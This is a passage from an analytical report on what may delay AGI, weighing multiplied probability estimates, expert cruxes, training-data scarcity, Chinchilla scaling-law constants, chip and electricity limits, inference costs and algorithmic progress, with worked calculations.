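The arithmetic is correct. The disasters at the end of the list matter less than one might expect, because the answer would still be only 1.1% if none of them could happen.

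A natural objection is that the events are linked, so it is wrong to multiply them as if they were independent. Suppose two events each have a 50% chance. If they are unrelated, both happen 25% of the time. If the same breakthrough would bring about both, they happen together 50% of the time. But the multiplication rule also works for linked events, as long as the second probability is conditional on the first:

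P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

With a shared breakthrough, the second factor is 100% and the product is 50%, as it should be. So the objection applies only to estimates that are not really conditional, not to the method itself. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say their estimates are conditional. For instance, they assume that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does and would run a higher risk of war.

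One pair of estimates still looks doubtful. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that computer hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and will improve by a factor of 100 at most, which would still leave it about 1,000 times less cost-efficient. Running costs can therefore fall below $25 an hour mainly if AGI needs far less computation than a brain. In that case AGI would also need fewer chips, so the chance of producing enough of them should be well above the estimated 46%.

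Raising that estimate to 90% takes the final answer from 0.40% to 0.78%. If cheap robots and fast learning also turn out to be more likely once the algorithms exist, say 90% and 80%, the answer rises to 2.3%. That is six times the published figure, but still far below what the judges believed. To get above 10%, the ten estimates would have to average about 79%, against 58% now. (These are geometric averages, the kind that suits a product.)

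The definition matters more than the links do. AI that does most cognitive work would not need robots, and it could exist before it was cheap or before factories made enough chips to run it everywhere. Without those three events, the product is

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.38 = 9%

where 0.38 is the chance of avoiding all five derailments. This is only a rough figure, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made their later estimates on the assumption that the earlier events had occurred. Still, the change of definition multiplies the answer by more than twenty.

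The table also provides a crude test of which obstacle is binding. The final probability would be about six times higher if running costs were certain to fall far enough, two and a half times higher if fast learning were certain, and almost unchanged if avoiding a depression were certain. Running costs are therefore the leading candidate, but they are not strictly binding, because the probabilities are multiplied together and raising any of the others would also raise the result.

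### Asking what would change people's minds

Some lists contain disagreements instead of obstacles. Sarma and colleagues identify three of what they call cruxes, which are specific questions whose different answers lead to different forecasts. The questions are whether current methods can reach AGI, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how quickly its abilities will grow once AI helps to develop AI.

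They divide the crux about current methods into two closely related questions that people often treat separately. The first is whether scaling laws will continue to hold for much larger models. The second is whether the resulting abilities will add up to general intelligence if the laws do hold. A larger training run can help answer the first question, but the second needs different evidence, because a model that follows the scaling law perfectly may still be unable to run a project for six months.

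Sarma and colleagues also suggest that planners should revise the assumptions behind forecasts that AGI is far off if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Both events are specific enough to be useful, although "substantially" is open to interpretation. But they would be better evidence about when AGI might arrive than about which obstacles had been delaying it. A laboratory could reach either one with more compute or with a new way of learning, so neither would settle the dispute over scaling.

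Another reason for caution is that language models wrote most of the first draft, as Sarma and colleagues disclose, though human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The cruxes are synthesized from published arguments, and the people on either side might not agree that these are the questions dividing them.

One method is to interview AI researchers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked them whether they saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research or large obstacles, and often asked what evidence would change their minds. The participants disagreed about the path, and one thought it would take a "quantum leap". The advantage of this method is that people commit to an answer before the evidence comes in. However, they can revise it later, and a researcher who named a milestone in 2026 can decide in 2028 that it was too easy.

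### Longer lists

In *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, looks for requirements of general intelligence from the viewpoints of AI research, anthropology, law and economics. One example is symbol grounding, the connection between a word and the thing it stands for. An AI researcher asks whether a model's symbols connect to anything except other symbols. An anthropologist observes that people build concepts by handling things. A lawyer adds that someone whose words do not refer to the shared world cannot be a witness or sign a contract, and an economist adds that such an agent cannot take part in a market.

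Bakshi started with thirty candidates and kept each one only if it met four conditions. It must be necessary for any general intelligence, not just the human kind. It must not follow from another item on the list. It must belong to a level of description that no other item covers. And it must have evidence from at least two fields. Merging the candidates that failed left 23 constraints in eight groups. Bakshi acknowledges that the first condition is hard to apply, because people are the only example of general intelligence anyone has been able to study.

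Bakshi concludes that neither a single advance in design nor scaling by itself can produce AGI, because the constraints belong to different levels and nobody can reduce one level to another. I don't think this follows. Economists cannot restate their laws about money as laws of physics, since money can be metal, paper or an entry in a computer. Yet a printing press, a purely physical device, can produce a great deal of money. Similarly, one change in training might ease constraints at several levels at once. Bakshi also offers five predictions, each with a kind of test and a result that would refute it, so his view need not rest on the argument about levels.

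Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind list frictions that could slow progress from AGI to superintelligence. They assume a system that already matches the median person on a very broad set of cognitive tasks, so a friction on their list is not necessarily an obstacle to AGI. Some of the frictions could also slow progress before AGI, such as the cost of ever larger models and the supply of chips and energy.

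### Where the lists agree

The table below compares five lists. It uses the six headings of the summary for AISI. The fifth list comes from *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey that sorts the weaknesses of current systems into five components. The lists use different terms, so some of the matches depend on judgement.

Lasting memory and reliability each appear in four of the five lists, and no obstacle appears in all five. The lists are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. AISI's study included a literature review, which will tend to repeat what earlier researchers wrote.

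An obstacle that appears only once may be as important as the others. Chips and electricity are missing from Cremer and Whittlestone's list because the interviewers asked about the limitations of deep learning, which don't include a shortage of electricity. Robots appear only where the definition of AGI includes physical work. So the table is better evidence of what researchers have noticed and what they were asked than of which obstacle is binding.

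| Obstacle | Cremer and Whittlestone | AISI | Hendrycks and colleagues | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting memory and learning on the job | Flexible memory, continual learning | Adaptability | Storing long-term memories | – | Persistent state, learning and adaptation |
| Reliability and awareness of error | Estimating uncertainty | Reliability | Hallucinations | – | Self-monitoring and control |
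| Messy surroundings | Brittle environments | Complex environments | – | – | Environment interaction |
| Long tasks without supervision | – | Tasks that take people a long time | – | – | Goal-directed autonomy |
| Results that are hard to check | Finding measures of success | Hard-to-verify tasks | – | – | – |
| Original ideas | Theorising and hypothesising | Original insight | – | – | – |
| Unfamiliar problems | Generalising across domains | – | Reasoning about new problems | – | – |
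| Grasp of the physical world | Object permanence | – | Vision, including intuitive physics | – | – |
| Fast learning | Learning from few examples | – | – | Learning faster than people | – |
| Hearing and speed | – | – | Hearing and speech, speed | – | – |
| Running costs, chips and electricity | – | – | – | Two of the ten events | – |
| Robots | – | – | – | One of the ten events | – |
| War, regulation and other derailments | – | – | – | Five of the ten events | – |
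| Conscious perception | Experience from a first-person perspective | – | – | – | – |

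## Running short of training data

Developers' need for human writing is growing much faster than the supply. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. By the usual rule, training text should grow with the square root of compute, because some of the added compute should go into a larger model. Fourfold growth in compute therefore doubles the text needed each year. If both trends lasted ten years, the supply of text would grow by about a third and the need for it about a thousandfold.

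The claim covers only human-written text. People learn to read and reason from a tiny fraction of what a model uses, so the need for so much text comes from current training methods.

### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in 2024. They count text in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and averages about 0.8 of an English word. They estimated that Google's index held 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text on each and four bytes to a token:

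250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure raises the median to 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is low quality. Villalobos and colleagues think that developers can use only 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making their models worse. But developers can train on that portion several times, which they treat as equivalent to having up to five times as much text. The two adjustments largely cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

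The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate gives

10 trillion × 2.4⁴ ≈ 330 trillion

which is close to the whole stock. The full calculation also takes account of how much compute developers are likely to have. Its median date for using up the stock is 2028, and its range is 2026 to 2032. The date is less sensitive to the size of the web than one might expect. Doubling the stock would delay it by less than ten months, because demand grows so quickly.

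The forecast has held up fairly well so far. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) reports, citing Stanford's 2025 AI Index, that training sets for language models double every eight months, or grow 2.8-fold a year. The largest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot*. Two years of growth from 10 trillion would give 58 trillion, so demand seems to be growing as forecast. The stock is still several times larger than any known training set, but several leading developers do not disclose the size of their training sets.

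Good text is scarcer than these totals suggest. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that raw text is abundant, but developers filter it heavily and train repeatedly on the best parts. Lovelace and colleagues think the shortage is worst in mathematics, code and languages with little writing online. Even Chinese may be one of these languages. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and that Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028. If Chinese pages are of average length, they contain under 7 trillion tokens (1.3% of 510 trillion), less than half of what Meta used to train Llama 3 in 2024. Chinese developers can also train on English, though, and good text in one language can partly make up for a lack of it in another.

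### Whether more text would help more than a larger model

A scaling law gives a way to compare the two. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A loss of 1.8 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 17%. N is the number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens in training. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. Researchers find the constants E, A, B, a and b by training many models and fitting the formula to the results.

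Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that developers had been using too little text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens against 300 billion). Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests, so the additional text improved performance more than Gopher's additional parameters did. Plenty of unused text was available at the time.

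Take a larger case, with N = 1 trillion parameters and D = 15 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so doubling N and doubling D cost the same in compute. With the published constants (A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7, b = 0.28), the two terms are

A/N^a = 406.4 / (10¹²)^0.34 = 0.0338

B/D^b = 410.7 / (1.5 × 10¹³)^0.28 = 0.0840

Doubling the model size N multiplies the first term by 2^−0.34, or 0.79, which cuts the loss by 0.0071. Doubling the amount of training text D multiplies the second term by 2^−0.28, or 0.82, which cuts the loss by 0.0148. Doubling the text therefore reduces the loss about twice as much as doubling the model size.

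That answer depends on constants that were probably wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the position and colour of each dot in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded their constants too much and that their fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. With the new constants (A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, b = 0.3658), more text and a larger model help about equally.

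A newer fit by Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, reverses the original answer. They trained models on a different collection of text, and under their constants, enlarging the model helps nearly twice as much as adding text. But their largest model had only 600 million parameters, so applying their constants to a trillion-parameter model is a very long extrapolation.

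| Constants | Cut in loss from doubling N | Cut in loss from doubling D | More useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 0.0071 | 0.0148 | Text, 2.1 to 1 |
| 2022, before rounding | 0.0072 | 0.0130 | Text, 1.8 to 1 |
| 2024 replication | 0.0069 | 0.0071 | About equal |
| 2026 fit to small models | 0.0147 | 0.0080 | Larger model, 1.8 to 1 |

The 2024 replication deserves the most trust of the four. It gives about 20 training tokens per parameter, which matches Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods and Chinchilla itself, whereas the published constants imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed the original practical advice. But the replication's estimate of B has a standard error of 1,293, more than half the estimate itself, so "about equal" is only a rough diagnosis. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers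 on scaling laws, also found that differences in method can lead to significantly different conclusions.

The choice of constants also affects how much a developer could gain from a larger model if the supply of text stopped at 15 trillion tokens. An infinitely large model would remove the first term and leave the second unchanged. With the published constants, the first term is 29% of the loss that training could still remove, compared with 51% with the replication's constants.

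Both figures may be too optimistic, because the formula treats the effects of model size and the amount of text as independent. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on small, fixed amounts of text and found that the penalty for having little text grew with model size.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to stretch a dataset is to train on it more than once. In a simple model of repetition, each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Suppose the fraction is 0.9 and the dataset has 1 trillion tokens. Four passes are then worth

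1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44 trillion

fresh tokens, and endless passes would be worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 trillion. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) fitted a curve of this general shape. In their experiments, as *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises them, up to about four passes were nearly as good as fresh text, gains remained worthwhile until about 16, and they ended at about 40.

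Later experiments found that too much repetition does harm. A model can overfit, which means that it memorises the training text at the expense of patterns that apply elsewhere, and its loss on new text then rises. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and found that each extra pass did more damage than the last, especially to larger models. In one test they had 500 million different tokens and a fixed compute budget. The original scaling law, which counts repeated tokens as new, recommended a 700-million-parameter model and ten passes. Their own formula recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model predicted new text better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 20.4. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between.)

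Better training methods can reduce the damage. Weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling a model's weights towards zero, makes memorising harder. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. They estimate that these changes together helped as much as using 5.17 times as much text with the standard method. Xu and colleagues randomly hid parts of the text during training, which had the same effect as using about 1.3 times as much text, even after they had raised the weight decay.

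Kim and colleagues made that estimate with 200 million tokens, 75,000 times fewer than in the worked example. They expect the gain to persist with more text. Qin and colleagues instead measured how much a repeated token helps compared with a fresh one, and found that repetition helped less as models grew. Their fitted formula implies that repeating 15 trillion tokens indefinitely would help a trillion-parameter model only as much as adding about 3 trillion fresh ones. This is another extreme extrapolation, but it is a reason not to assume that four passes will work nearly as well as fresh data at every model size.

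### Text written by models

Models can produce plenty of text, but another model may not be able to learn much from it. In 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. That is not far from Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

Shumailov and colleagues (2023) found that when each model trains on the output of the one before, the text becomes increasingly uniform and unrealistic, a process called "model collapse". Rare material is especially vulnerable. If an unusual idiom appears once in a million sentences, a model may write half a million sentences without using it, and a second model trained only on those sentences cannot learn it.

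Developers can guard against collapse by mixing human text into the training data each time, so that the idiom keeps coming back. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing helped, including one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), but conclude only that it reduces the problem "to some extent". Collapse is therefore mostly a danger for developers who train carelessly, or who can no longer tell which web pages a person wrote. But even if mixing prevents collapse, a model may learn little more than it would have from the human text alone.

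The evidence is better for rewriting human text in more useful forms, such as questions and answers. Qin and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which rephrased web pages made pretraining about three times faster, and a 2025 study in which a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made it five to ten times faster. Faster training saves compute, but it does not by itself show that rephrasing can replace missing text. In Qin and colleagues' own experiments, rephrasing helped small models, and they predict that it will be ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or more. However, they rephrased the text with a weak model of only 1.7 billion parameters. A stronger model might add explanations and facts that the original page lacked, so their prediction may not apply to the leading laboratories.

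### Data from practice, pictures and private messages

Synthetic data has worked best where a computer can check it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and its AlphaGeometry trained entirely on synthetic geometry problems. The check supplies information the model did not have. For example, a program can generate a thousand attempted proofs, discard the 990 that fail and train on the rest.

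Reinforcement learning applies the same idea to language models, since every scored attempt is new data. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that models that reason at length are already helping to create better training data for their successors. They also mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated, many of them in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check step by step. A developer could train on the checked proofs. Training on scored output is probably the most promising way around the shortage, but it depends on automatic scoring, which most kinds of work lack.

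Villalobos and colleagues put the world's stock of images at the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion. Even if all of it were as useful as text, adding it to the indexed web would meet demand for less than two more years at 2.4-fold growth. Private posts and messages might add another year and a half, but training on them would violate people's privacy, and they are split among rival companies. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that even ten million people paid to type eight hours a day would produce only 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

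### Signs that data is binding

If developers badly needed more text, we would expect them to pay more for it. They seldom publish what they pay for licensed archives or for training environments, which are simulated tasks with a score attached, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence of demand. Heffernan, in *A KXCO warning*, a post for a company that sells private AI systems, cites figures from the network company Cloudflare showing that 52% of automated crawlers' requests on its network in June 2026 were to collect AI training data, up from 22% in spring 2025. That suggests strong demand, but crawling is cheap, and many companies may be copying the same pages. Heffernan also cites a US court's finding that Anthropic downloaded over seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. Anthropic evidently valued books highly even when there was plenty of unused web text.

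OpenAI also pays for human work that its own models could imitate. The French article *Des prestataires chargés de former l'IA d'OpenAI ont été licenciés* relays a 404 Media report that contractors hired to help train OpenAI's models were fired for using AI to do the work. Some of these contractors review answers, though, so the case is better evidence of demand for human judgement than of a shortage of text. Similarly, a rising price for training environments would suggest that developers lacked tasks on which models can practise and be scored, which they might want even with unlimited text.

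Repeated passes over the same text are already common, according to Lovelace and colleagues, but they are a weak sign of a data shortage. In 2022 Chinchilla was trained on 3.4 passes over Wikipedia but only about an eighth of the available code from the software site GitHub. Its developers repeated Wikipedia because of its high quality. Many passes over an entire training collection would be much stronger evidence.

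Progress in fields with little human text is mixed. Lovelace and colleagues list mathematics and code among the fields where data is scarcest, yet AI has made some of its most striking advances in both. Besides the mathematical manuscripts, Genewein and colleagues mention a model that converted 500,000 lines of software from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Automatic checking seems to have made up for much of the shortage in these fields. A lack of data better explains slow progress in robotics. Construction Physics points out that robots have no public stock of examples comparable to the web, so people often have to create examples by steering a robot through each task. But robots also face mechanical problems, which more data would not solve.

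The most direct sign of a data shortage should be the returns from larger pretraining runs. If fresh text had run out, models would start to do worse than a scaling law based on fresh text predicts, but OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did not. The trends in Stanford's 2025 index do not show a shortage either. Training compute was doubling every five months, or growing 5.3-fold a year, so by the square-root rule training sets needed to grow 2.3-fold a year, and they were growing 2.8-fold. The two trends cover somewhat different groups of models and end before the most recent training runs. Leading developers have published too little about those runs to repeat the comparison.

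## Limits on chips, electricity and money

Much of AI's progress has come from larger training runs. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth slowed and nothing replaced it, progress would probably slow too.

### Four ceilings on the largest training run

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examines in detail how long this growth can last. It measures training runs in FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, the largest in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much. Epoch AI estimated how large a run each of four limits would allow.

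For electricity, the calculation starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed about 1,700 watts:

16,000 × 1,700 W ≈ 27 MW

The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that saving, and runs to last three times as long, which spreads the work out:

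27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

That is nearly the full capacity of the Grand Coulee Dam, the largest power station in the United States. On the supply side, American data centres could grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW of that and leave 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might control a third of the AI share and put 80% of its portion into one run:

30 GW × 0.33 × 0.80 ≈ 8 GW

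Allowing for uncertainty, the range is 2 to 45 GW. A single site would probably have 5 GW at most, so the company might have to link data centres at several sites. Google has reportedly already trained one model that way.

The same run would need almost 20 million H100s, or newer chips with the same total computing power ("H100-equivalents"). In 2024, the main limits on chip production were making high-bandwidth memory and packaging it with the processor. Silicon was less scarce, because AI chips took only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Epoch AI expected production to grow by 30% to 100% a year, enough for one company to devote about 100 million H100-equivalents to a run.

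The data limit covers images and video as well as text. The remaining limit is delay. A model trains on one batch of data at a time, and the program must adjust the weights before starting the next batch. Each batch also has to pass through the model's layers in order, with chips exchanging results along the way, which takes at least 110 microseconds per layer on 2024 hardware. A model with 1,000 layers would need at least 0.11 seconds per batch, so nine months would allow at most about 215 million batches, however many chips the company owned. Larger batches help, but only up to a certain size.

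| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP | Compared with the 2 × 10²⁹ trend |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 0.1 to 10 times |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 0.5 to 25 times |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 0.3 to 1,000 times |
| Delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 15 to 500 times |

A training run needs all four, so the lowest limit determines how large the run can be. Epoch AI thought electricity would probably bind first and chips second, but the ranges overlap so much that this order is far from certain.

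Electricity supply also looked easier to expand. A gas plant takes under two years to build, and by 2030 power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips. But transmission lines take about ten years, and new power plants in the United States had recently been waiting an average of five years for a grid connection. Electricity may therefore limit a company that needs power within a year more than one that plans five years ahead.

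### The ceilings in 2026

Chip supply has grown within the range forecast in 2024. Epoch AI's forecast that year implied that new computing capacity would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year, based on growth in the number of chips and a 44% yearly improvement in each one. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that actual growth since 2024 had been about 2.5-fold a year. Manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. At 2.5-fold growth, the total would reach 790 million by the end of 2029. A company with 26% of them would have about 205 million, twice the central estimate from 2024.

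Powering them all would be harder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the draw of the first 15 million at over 10 GW, before cooling and other overheads. If chips become 2.7 times as efficient over the four years, which is the past trend, the larger stock would need

10 GW × (790 / 15) / 2.7 ≈ 195 GW

If half of the chips were in the United States, they would use about a fifth of the electricity the country generated in 2023, and three times what the 2024 study expected to be available for AI there. This crude extrapolation suggests that electricity will limit the world's total AI computing before chip factories do.

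The largest single training run needs much less power. In a later paper with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. The largest known run by spring 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take a 400-fold increase. If compute grows fourfold each year, that would take a little over four years from Grok 4's release in July 2025, or until late 2029.

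The data centers may be late, though. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. But no site is likely to be much larger than xAI's Colossus 2, which has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should bring the largest site back to the trend in early 2028, with 3.7 million. If the trend continued after that, one site would have the necessary 20 million by mid-2029.

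Training compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer, but they cannot keep lengthening forever. A developer that trained for two years would miss the better methods developed in that time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that the growth of training compute will fall from 4.8-fold to 3.2-fold a year once runs last a full year, around March 2029.

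### The cost of running a model

Epoch AI estimates that AI's electricity goes in roughly equal parts to training models, running experiments and serving users. Unlike training, serving users adds a new cost with every question.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that this burden will get worse and persist. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his case and disputes it. Ord thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so each gain in ability raises the cost of every later task. He also thinks reinforcement learning itself gives poor returns. His main evidence is a chart for OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose only from 33% to 66%, about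 half as many points. Gaining all 60 points through training would therefore take two such steps, or

100 × 100 = 10,000

times the compute.

Epoch AI agrees that the longer outputs matter but doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis, and the slopes are based on only a few points. Training methods have also probably improved since o1. In one set of smaller experiments, each increase in compute improved performance more than twice as much with a newer method of reinforcement learning as with an older one.

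Epoch AI's main reply is that the cost of any given ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that cost $50,000 when a model could first do it would cost $500 two years later. Costs fall because developers train small models to imitate large ones, newer models need fewer steps, and chips improve. Epoch AI concedes that very small models may never be good general agents, and that models trained to imitate others tend to do better on tests than in real work.

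Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, because they are describing different buyers. A law firm can wait two years for the price to fall, but a laboratory trying to build AGI needs the newest model now and pays the high price again with every generation. That bill can grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value, at list prices, of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use was recently doubling about every month. High prices for using models could slow the research that leads to AGI, though they would not prevent AGI from existing.

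Compute bills can also rise because models are doing larger tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, separates this from paying more for the same task. Suppose an agent uses $10 of compute on a task that takes a person an hour, and $400 on one that takes 40 hours. Both cost $10 per hour of human work, which is below most professional wages. If the longer task cost $40,000, a firm would hire a person instead. Redwood Research thinks most of the recent progress did not depend on unsustainable spending per task.

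### Why estimates of falling prices disagree

Published estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper differ widely. Epoch AI has reported that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of running whole tests and found that the cost of reaching a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Emberson and Roodman (2026), cited by Genewein and colleagues, estimate a 13-fold yearly fall for tests of reasoning, mathematics and science.

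The price of a token can move in the opposite direction from the price of a finished task. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score, 8.6 times fewer, but the total cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have become almost three times as expensive. Someone who tracked only token prices would have seen AI get more expensive, although the same work got cheaper. A task can also get more expensive while tokens get cheaper, if the model writes far more of them.

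Competition also lowers prices. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* found that prices fell more slowly for models with open licences than for all models together, and suggested that cheap open models had pushed down the prices of later commercial ones. A company can cut its profit margin only so far, so the part of the fall that comes from shrinking margins cannot go on for long.

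None of these figures gives the cost of the best available model. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on advanced tests required more expensive models. The price of the best model can rise even while the price of matching last year's performance falls tenfold.

### Signs of a shortage

A shortage delays AGI only if it makes a laboratory's training runs or experiments smaller or later. Many of the visible signs of a shortage instead show that demand for existing models exceeds the capacity to run them.

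Rationing is the clearest example of a shortage of computing capacity. By May 2026, Anthropic had reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and was encouraging them to work at quieter times. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people use grows about tenfold. Users may respond by switching to smaller models, which would worsen the service for some of them without delaying AGI.

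Long tasks make a shortage of computing power worse. NVIDIA's latest chips at the end of 2025 could have produced about 20 billion tokens a second for 8,000-token requests, but only 500 million for 128,000-token requests. An agent that works on a project for weeks must keep a lot in its context window, so a shortage would affect it long before it affected someone making a short request.

Memory chips were already scarce in 2024, when manufacturers had sold nearly all their high-bandwidth memory until 2026. Yet Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models. For comparison, the world has about 30 million software engineers. If the first AGI needed ten times as much memory as those models, the same supply could still run at least three million copies.

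Chip prices are harder to interpret. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. The high price is a sign that chips are scarce, but it doesn't show whether buyers want them for training models or serving them. Laboratories can also get more chips by outbidding other users. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Taking over the rest would give them three to five times as much, but they could do that only once.

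The long wait for a grid connection and the expected pause in record-breaking data centers matter more for AGI because both can directly limit a training run. But a data center may be late because it lacks chips, workers or permits rather than power, and a company can sometimes link two smaller sites instead of using a single large one.

Planned spending suggests that money is not binding yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports Greg Brockman's testimony that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Revenue has also grown quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annual revenue at over $40 billion, up from $13 billion a year earlier.

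This cannot continue for many more years. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year. At that rate, $40 billion a year in late 2026 becomes

$40 billion × 4³ ≈ $2.6 trillion

in late 2029, or about 4% of everything the world pays its workers. Investors might pay that if AI were replacing a good deal of human labour, but probably not otherwise. The cloud companies are already near one limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

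The best sign that chips or power are a binding limit would be a laboratory postponing a large training run because it could not get enough of them. A pause for safety reasons would not count, but outsiders may struggle to distinguish the two because laboratories rarely publish their training schedules.

### Better algorithms instead of more chips

Better algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips, but estimates of how fast they improve depend on how improvement is measured. Researchers can take an old result, such as the image-recognition network AlexNet's score in 2012, and measure how much compute later algorithms need to match it. By this measure, algorithms improved about threefold a year over a decade. Studies of language models found similar or somewhat higher rates over shorter periods. A newer estimate of sixfold a year combines recent models' scores on many tests. It is based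 on systems more relevant to AGI, but it may be too high if developers have trained their models to do well on those tests.

The estimates for running models differ instead in whether they cover algorithms alone or also hardware and pricing. Genewein and colleagues cite a rate of about threefold a year for models with published weights, where researchers can isolate the effect of algorithms. The faster falls in market prices reflect all three.

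Suppose that training compute stopped growing tomorrow and algorithms went on improving threefold a year. Until now the two together have multiplied effective compute by

4 × 3 = 12

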